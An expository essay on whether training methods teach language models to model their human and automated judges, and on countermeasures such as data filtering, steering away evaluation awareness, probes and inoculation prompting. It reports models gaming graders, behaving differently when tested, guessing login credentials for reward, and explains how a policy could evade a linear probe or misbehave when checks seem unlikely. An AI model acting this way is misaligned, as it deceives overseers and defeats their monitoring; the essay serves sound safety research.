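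Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the reward model with a preference model. This network reads two answers, *y* and *y*′, and estimates the probability 𝒫(*y* ≻ *y*′) that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Developers can start from a language model prompted to compare answers and then train it on human verdicts. The goal is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

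$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[\mathcal{P}(y\succ y')\big]$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This equilibrium exists even when preferences are cyclic.

One of their examples shows how this differs from maximizing a reward. In a version with three medicine answers, 32 percent of raters prefer B to A, 34 percent prefer A to C, and 34 percent prefer C to B. Each group has no other preferences. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores A slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximizes the reward without a KL penalty always answers A. If the first group grows to 34 percent and the other two fall to 33 percent each, that policy always answers B. The Nash policy barely changes, going from answering A, B and C 34, 34 and 32 percent of the time to 33, 33 and 34 percent.

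Munos and colleagues consider the mixture a better match for the diversity of raters. This is a good argument for matters of taste, but here the mixture gives about a third of users a wrong answer about their medicine. When A and B are the only answers and 60 percent prefer B, the Nash policy without a KL penalty always gives B.

Training approximates this equilibrium by having the policy compete with a blend of itself and the starting policy. The preference model compares an answer from each, and the policy's reward is its estimated chance of winning. On a summarization task judged by a language model, the best Nash-trained policy beat an RLHF policy in 60 percent of comparisons. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison wasn't fair, because the two methods relied on different learned models, and that they weren't trying to show theirs was superior. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from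 Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a simple version, in which the policy competes only with itself, is equivalent to running IPO on freshly generated answers, and adds a more stable version.

Nash learning still assumes that the order of two answers doesn't affect the probability that a person prefers each one, although people sometimes favor whichever they see first. It also gives every rater equal weight and ignores how strongly they feel. The preference model is still a learned model of human verdicts, and it is harder to inspect exhaustively than a reward model. Scoring 128,000 one-word replies takes 128,000 runs of a reward model, but comparing every pair would take about 8 billion runs of a preference model.

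### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes human verdicts from part of training. The policy writes a solution, and a program compares the final answer with a reference or runs the code against tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Developers need neither a choice model nor a reward model for these tasks, and a rater's fondness for confident answers does not affect the score.

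For the medicine question, a program could look for the correct dose in each answer. If A passes and B fails, the same KL formula with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of A by exp(10), so a policy that started evenly split would give B about once in 22,000 tries. But the program couldn't judge whether A hedges appropriately or whether a worried patient would understand the answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that such checkers are limited to tasks such as mathematics and code. Even in these tasks, a policy can pass a multiple-choice question by guessing, so developers often discard such questions or require a written answer.

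People still choose the tasks and write many of the reference answers and tests. These give some evidence of what people want, but much less of how they judge. The policy also retains what it learned about people from its pretraining text, and it can learn to produce what an automated grader rewards instead of what the user wants.

RLVR is now a standard part of training. In September 2026, Lambert lists it with instruction tuning and preference training as the three main methods for turning a pretrained language model into a useful one. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, has the best-documented recipe. DeepSeek first trained it on more than 100,000 examples of reasoning, then applied RLVR at large scale, then trained it on about 800,000 filtered examples, a quarter of them general requests. A final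 stage combined verifiable rewards with reward models trained on preferences, so human verdicts still affected the finished model. The larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed similar recipes.

Some recipes from 2026 train several specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to imitate them all. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nine specialists, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each have more than ten. The final model could pick up a reward model's preferences from a specialist without ever being scored by that reward model. These published recipes are weaker evidence about how companies train models whose methods they keep private.

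### Language models as judges

For tasks that no program can check, developers can have a language model judge the answers by written rules. In one version, the judge compares pairs of answers, and developers train an ordinary reward model on its verdicts. Wu cites a 2023 study in which this method worked about as well as RLHF. The method replaces the human raters but usually keeps the Bradley–Terry loss.

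In another version, the judge scores each answer against a rubric. Lambert's example is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Some criteria are easy to check, such as naming exactly five artifacts, while others require taste, such as conveying a sense of intrigue. A language model typically writes a separate rubric for each training prompt. One set of instructions for science questions specifies 7 to 20 criteria, with weights of up to 5 for important points and negative weights for common mistakes. Lambert considers rubrics an established training method that has improved skills such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

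Suppose the rubric for the medicine question gives 5 points for correcting the user's false belief, 2 for mentioning real uncertainty and 4 for being clear and reassuring. A meets the first two criteria and B only the third, so A wins by 7 to 4. But if the judge shares that false belief, it will award the 5 points to B, which then wins by 9 to 2. The result depends on a fact that the rubric doesn't contain and the judge has to supply.

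Small changes to the instructions can also reverse a verdict. Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare summaries from their DPO model with summaries from an RLHF model. When they asked only which summary covered the important points better, GPT-4 chose the DPO summary 47 percent of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, the figure rose to 54 percent, closer to the 58 percent among human raters. Under the first instructions, GPT-4 tended to favor longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, which was not apparent from the instructions themselves.

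A language-model judge gets its knowledge of people from its pretraining text and often from further training on human preferences. Wang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is now the mainstream way to train judges that write a critique before their verdict. The judge is rewarded when its verdict matches a recorded preference, which serves as the "verifiable" answer. Training the judge therefore still depends on human verdicts, even if no person rates the policy's answers.

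Wang and colleagues found that many of these judges' correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, including 26 percent of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent from a small open judge. The judges may therefore be harder to audit than they look when compared with a reward model that produces only a number. In one case, a judge called two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and preferred one for its structure. A person had preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors. In the medicine example, a judge like this might choose A for its layout, then switch to B once somebody improved B's formatting.

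Wang and colleagues measured these shares by having a language model compare the judges' critiques with critiques written by people. On 49 critiques they labeled themselves, this method was right about nine times out of ten, so the percentages are approximate. They then rewarded judges for matching people's main reasons as well as their verdicts, which improved both critiques and verdicts. Few datasets include written human critiques, so they trained another network to predict whether a judge's critique would match a person's. The improved judge therefore depends on more information about people and on an additional learned model of how they reason.

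### Human models in each method

The table treats each method separately, although developers often combine several of them in one pipeline.

| Method | Explicit choice model | Learned model of human verdicts | Emergent judge modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Bradley–Terry, in the reward model's loss | A separate reward model | Possible in the policy |
| DPO | Bradley–Terry, in the policy's loss | In the policy, measurable by comparison with the starting policy | Possible, and hard to separate from the learned model |
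| Nash learning | No scores or curve, but swapping two answers must reverse the probabilities | A separate network that compares two answers | Possible in the policy |
| Verifiable rewards | None | None for the tasks a program checks | Possible, with the program as the judge |
| Language-model judges | None in a rubric; usually Bradley–Terry if developers train a reward model on the judge's verdicts | In the judge, from pretraining and often from human preference data | Possible, with the language model as the judge |

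## Can a policy be kept from modeling its judges?

A policy can still develop an emergent model of its judges under every method in the table, because knowing how its answers are scored can help it score higher. Some proposals would keep the knowledge needed for such a model out of the policy or delete it later. Others leave the knowledge in place and try to stop training from rewarding its use.

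### Withholding information about people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest starting with the training data. They think an AI that learns in a virtual world generated by a program is much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from text and video made by people. They also want developers to decide early whether modeling people is a good idea, and then build systems that do it either very well or not at all.

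In 2021, Christiano considered keeping a system ignorant of people so that it wouldn't learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly, a problem he had described himself. With no model of people to reuse, the system might answer honestly. He accepted that this remedy would break his particular arguments for expecting the problem, but he still advised against relying on it.

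He expected some information about people to leak. Anything people have made contains hints about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. An honest policy may have no use for these hints, but a policy that predicts people's answers can use all of them. In the earlier example with 10,000 training questions, predicting people's mistakes saved about 800 bits. If a description of how people make mistakes takes 5,000 bits, a system that had to learn all of it from scratch would do better to answer honestly. If the system had already learned nine-tenths of the description from its surroundings, only 500 bits would remain, less than the 800 saved, so it would do better to predict people's answers.

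The training questions and answers also reveal information about people. To learn to answer whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, a system has to connect its own picture of the world with the words people use. The answers it trains on also reflect what people notice and miss. Christiano thought they contained enough information for a system to work out how people see the world and answer from that point of view. Hiding other facts about people would not prevent this.

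Christiano's more general objection was that safety would depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. Cryptographers avoid designs that are secure only while nobody knows how they work, and prefer to keep only a key secret. Christiano saw more hope in having other AI systems take part in training, to make the process too complex for a policy to predict. He compared this to hiding a key. But he preferred methods that would work even if the system understood both people and its own training.

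Developers would also need a way to check that a system lacks knowledge about people. They could train a second network to extract facts about people from the first network's internal activity, and train the first network to make the extraction fail. This would work for a random number, which the second network could learn only from that activity. But the second network can learn facts about people in its own training, and then answer questions about them whatever the first network contains. If developers prevent this by limiting what the second network can learn, the first network might store the facts in a form that the weaker network can't read.

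### Choice of task and feedback

Garrabrant returned to the subject in a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on what developers want it to do, and much less on where its feedback comes from. A system for physics problems needs to know little about people, while one for marketing needs to know a lot.

Garrabrant replied that feedback still teaches a system about people if they judge how it reasons as well as whether its results are right. An experiment can test a physics prediction, but a person has to judge whether an argument was reasonable, and a system that learns to satisfy that judgment learns about the person. Debate and similar methods depend on this kind of oversight. Shah agreed for physics, guessing that judging the reasoning might increase the information about people in a system tenfold, a number he said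 he had made up. For marketing, he thought it would add about 1 percent, because the task already involves so much knowledge of people.

Rewards from answer checkers can produce a policy that models its judge, even though they are feedback on results and so, by this argument, should bring in little information about people. In the o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues, the documents described a grader that was a program, and the model became more sensitive to the grader's preferences during training.

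By the time of the conversation, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models was that they make a system harder to audit. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of effort, researchers might learn to tell whether a very capable system was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was trying to manipulate them or doing its job legitimately. On this view, a ban on all thinking about people would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. An auditor who found a representation of patients' beliefs in a theorem prover would know that something was wrong. Finding one in a medical assistant would not show manipulation, because the assistant needs it to correct patients' false beliefs, though it could also use it to exploit them.

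Shah was more optimistic about oversight. Garrabrant acknowledged that doing without human guidance is also risky, because a system that had to learn to reason on its own might do so in ways people can't follow. He considered this risk different in kind from manipulation, didn't say which was greater, and wanted researchers to work on both.

Shah thought a system limited to science might be the safer choice at slightly above human ability, but a far more capable one would frighten him more. If it had goals, it would probably seek resources, which would give it a reason to learn about people, and it could do so quickly. Garrabrant answered that he didn't want to avoid human models forever. He hoped a science system could first produce technology that made the rest of the problem easier.

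Programs that learn Go by playing against themselves show that some systems can work without modeling humans. Shah favored directing AI toward physics and engineering rather than sales, but he would have bet that a system couldn't learn general scientific reasoning without learning from people. Developers have since moved toward learning from people, and today's leading systems start by training on enormous amounts of human text.

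### Filtering and unlearning

Developers can therefore realistically withhold only particular topics from a language model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a way to withhold knowledge related to biological weapons. A series of filters, some using fixed rules and others using trained classifiers, removes documents on the topic before pretraining. The goal is a model that durably lacks this knowledge but knows about as much as other models about everything else.

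Developers can also try to make a finished model unlearn a topic, but anyone who has the weights can train the model on it again. Earlier work cited in *DETER* (2026) showed that filtering the training data is substantially more durable. *DETER* tested whether combining filtering with a training procedure that actively suppresses learning about the topic would be more durable still. It used medical knowledge as the topic and trained models of up to 1 billion parameters from scratch. Retraining restored the knowledge much less easily in models given the combined treatment than in models with filtering alone or with unlearning, and other abilities suffered only slightly.

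These results probably don't carry over to knowledge of people in general. A classifier can recognize a document about medicine or dangerous viruses, but almost any text contains information about its author or intended readers. A product review shows what pleases people, and a forum argument shows how they react to being corrected. Removing all such text would leave very little to train on.

Developers could filter more narrowly, removing papers on reward models and their known biases. This might help, because the model that Marks and colleagues trained exploited biases it had learned about only from text. But a policy can also learn about its judges from its rewards. In the medical experiments, the threat is an outsider who retrains the model on the missing topic. Here, the developers themselves would reteach the model about its judges through reinforcement learning, for as long as they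 kept improving it.

### Suppressing awareness of tests

Researchers can also leave a model's knowledge of its judges in place and weaken its representation of them while it runs. Most of this work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make safety tests hard to interpret. In one test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 found that a machine was about to fill a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. The model called this a classic safety test, considered what the "correct" behavior for the evaluation would be, and decided to alert someone. The transcript can't show whether it would have done the same if it had thought the patient was real. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model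 so often mentioned being tested.

Anthropic tried suppressing this awareness in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. The researchers compared the network's activity on matched prompts, as Anthropic does to build its probes, and obtained a vector *v* for each layer. While the model worked, they changed its activity *h* to

$$h'=h-s\,v$$

with the strength *s* at 0.1. At a strength of 1, the vector would have been as long as the average activity in the middle layer. They chose 0.1 because it was roughly the most they could use without making the model's output strange. They used one vector for recognizing tests, one for sensitivity to monitoring and one for behaving differently when observed. For comparison, they also made vectors from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

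With any of the three relevant vectors, the model mentioned tests less often and behaved moderately worse in automated audits. The largest change was that it cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. It also became slightly more willing to deceive users and to follow harmful instructions from the companies deploying it, although no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, the model misbehaved less than the unmodified Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that some, but not most, of its good behavior depended on suspecting a test.

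When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos 5 at a tenth of the strength, the results were less clear. Only the vector for behaving differently when observed clearly reduced mentions of tests and increased misbehavior, and some of the irrelevant vectors affected misbehavior by a comparable amount. A vector can also have effects that its name doesn't suggest. Outside researchers had found that one of those used might also make the model friendlier and more conversational. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often still identified the problem with a request in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Awareness of a test may therefore affect whether the model acts on its concerns more than whether it notices them.

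Other attempts have also had mixed results. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing evaluation awareness did not increase self-preservation bias in either of two models. It could not apply the method to Claude Haiku 4.5, which showed signs of evaluation awareness in 42.6 percent of cases, the highest rate in the study.

The LessWrong post *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* reports an experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. The researchers built a steering vector from the difference between prompts saying that a script would check the answer and prompts saying that a person would evaluate it. Steering the model toward the script made it more violent and manipulative, and steering it toward the person made it less so.

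A reader noticed that the prompts also differed in what the judge rewarded: the script looked for the correct answer, while the person rated overall quality. The reader separated the two differences in a smaller replication, which included a scenario testing whether the model will cause someone's death. With weak steering, the original vector moved the score for killing from 0.54 when steered toward the human judge to 0.88 when steered toward the script. The part of the vector specific to who was judging left the score at 0.72 in both directions, while the part specific to what was rewarded moved it from 0.56 to 0.78. With steering three times as strong, even a random vector made a difference of 0.18. Deleting the "automated grader" vector might therefore remove something other than the model's idea of a grader.

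None of these edits removes a human model in the sense used here. The representation is still in the weights and has its full effect again as soon as the edit stops.

### Penalties and detectors

Developers usually respond to bad behavior by training against it. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work well on a reward-seeking policy, which might learn only that the behavior loses reward in certain settings.

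Suppose a policy gives whichever answer about the medicine it expects to score higher. The wrong answer, B, earns 0.41 more than the correct one, A, but it loses 10 points if a fact-checking program examines it. If the policy thinks the chance of a check is *q*, B pays whenever

$$0.41-10\,q>0$$

or whenever *q* is below 4.1 percent. Training with the fact-checker teaches the policy to expect checks on questions like those in training. The policy can still give B when a question looks unlikely to be checked. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers the threshold to 0.41 percent without changing how the policy decides.

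Training on a wider variety of situations may not help either, because a policy that correctly predicts what each grader wants still loses no reward. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which alignment training generalized significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

Developers who have a probe for grader awareness could also penalize high readings. The policy could then lower the reading by no longer representing the grader, or by representing it in a way that the probe misses. If the probe computes *w*·*h*, any change *u* at right angles to *w* leaves the reading the same:

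$$w\cdot(h+u)=w\cdot h\quad\text{if}\quad w\cdot u=0$$

In a network where *h* has 4,096 numbers, 4,095 independent directions meet this condition, leaving plenty of room to store the information elsewhere. Both solutions would earn the same reward and produce a low probe reading, so the developers could no longer use the probe to tell them apart.

Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of the later training of Claude Mythos 5 but never used their scores directly as a training signal. It did sometimes fix training problems that the probes helped reveal. Such fixes also select for models that the probes don't flag, but only once per fix instead of at every training step. Similarly, for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic generally kept the tools, prompts and detailed scenarios in its behavioral alignment tests separate from those in training.

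A safer way to use the findings of detectors and reviews is to correct the rewards. Some of the computer tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and related cheating spread to tasks outside its training. Anthropic then checked every task in that part of the training mix and removed the faulty ones from future runs. With fewer faulty tasks, a policy gains less from following the grader instead of the developers' intentions.

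### Inoculation prompting

Developers can't find every flaw in their rewards. Inoculation prompting is meant to limit the damage from the flaws that remain. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leave it out when people use the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) explains the idea with a simple model. Training pushes a trait such as sycophancy to whatever level the training signal favors. If the instruction has already brought the trait close to that level, training changes it little.

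For example, suppose developers want to train the medicine policy on clear, well-organized answers, but 90 percent of them agree with the user's false belief. The policy starts out giving the wrong answer 30 percent of the time, so ordinary training would raise this by 60 points, to 90 percent. Now suppose an instruction to agree with the user makes the policy give the wrong answer 85 percent of the time before any training. Training with that instruction then adds only 5 points. If half of that change carries over to prompts without the instruction, users will get the wrong answer 32.5 percent of the time instead of 90.

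This explanation fits imitation better than RLHF, because a KL penalty doesn't set a fixed level for the trait. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of giving B rise by a factor of 58 whether or not the prompt contains the instruction, unless the instruction also changes the scores. Højmark and colleagues instead explain the benefit by saying that the instruction makes the rewarded behavior match what the developers asked for, so the policy has less reason to learn that the two conflict.

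An instruction works better the more strongly it brings out a trait before training, and developers can measure how strongly it does so without an expensive training run. Strong instructions can be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behavior often failed to produce it, possibly because the model refused. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one prompt, and the most effective told the model to play a villainous and wicked advisor.

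The trait doesn't disappear. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, which can make models misbehave in unrelated ways. They used an instruction describing the model as malicious and evil. The trained model rarely misbehaved without that instruction, but telling it "You are evil" easily brought the behavior back. Telling it that it wrote insecure code, or even secure code, also did so to some degree.

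The method had therefore tied the behavior to a trigger broader than the instruction itself. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow that trigger. In one test, the developers want the model to learn to write in French but not in capital letters, which also appear in the training examples. Only the examples in capitals come with an instruction to use them. The others come with neutral prompts, unrelated statements or instructions not to use capitals, so the model sees many prompts that should not set off the behavior.

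Developers could inoculate a policy against reward-seeking by instructing it during training to satisfy the grader regardless of what the user wants. The policy would still learn what the grader rewards, but it would be following instructions when it satisfied the grader. If the method worked as intended, the policy would use that knowledge only when instructed to. An auditor would have to check that other cues, such as an ordinary user mentioning a test, didn't trigger the same behavior.

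Developers can also give a policy better reasons for good behavior. Anthropic reports that teaching Claude the principles behind good behavior can work better than showing it examples alone, and that doing both seems to work best. Its evidence includes tests that tempt the model to misbehave, but a policy that recognized those tests could pass them without having adopted the principles.

### The cost in usefulness

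Removing all knowledge of people would make an assistant much less useful. In one test described by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview was the assistant for a fictional credit union. A user asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts, said a point about power of attorney wouldn't matter, and kept returning to what would happen after their death. The model inferred that the user might be suicidal and gently mentioned crisis lines, which it could not have done without knowing how people in distress talk.

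Descriptions of the model's internal activity in the same conversation presented the exchange as a test, with a rubric for warm and careful crisis support. An ideal edit would remove the rubric and keep the concern for the user. But here both depend on knowing what a good response to a distressed person looks like, and nobody has shown that a network stores the two separately.

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a system that can prove theorems or manufacture objects atom by atom without knowing anything about people. Someone would still have to turn what people want into tasks that don't mention people, and explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about.

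The conflict is sharpest when users rate the answers they receive. The medicine policy has to recognize a patient's false belief to correct it, and if that patient then rates the answer, the policy has also recognized something its judge believes.
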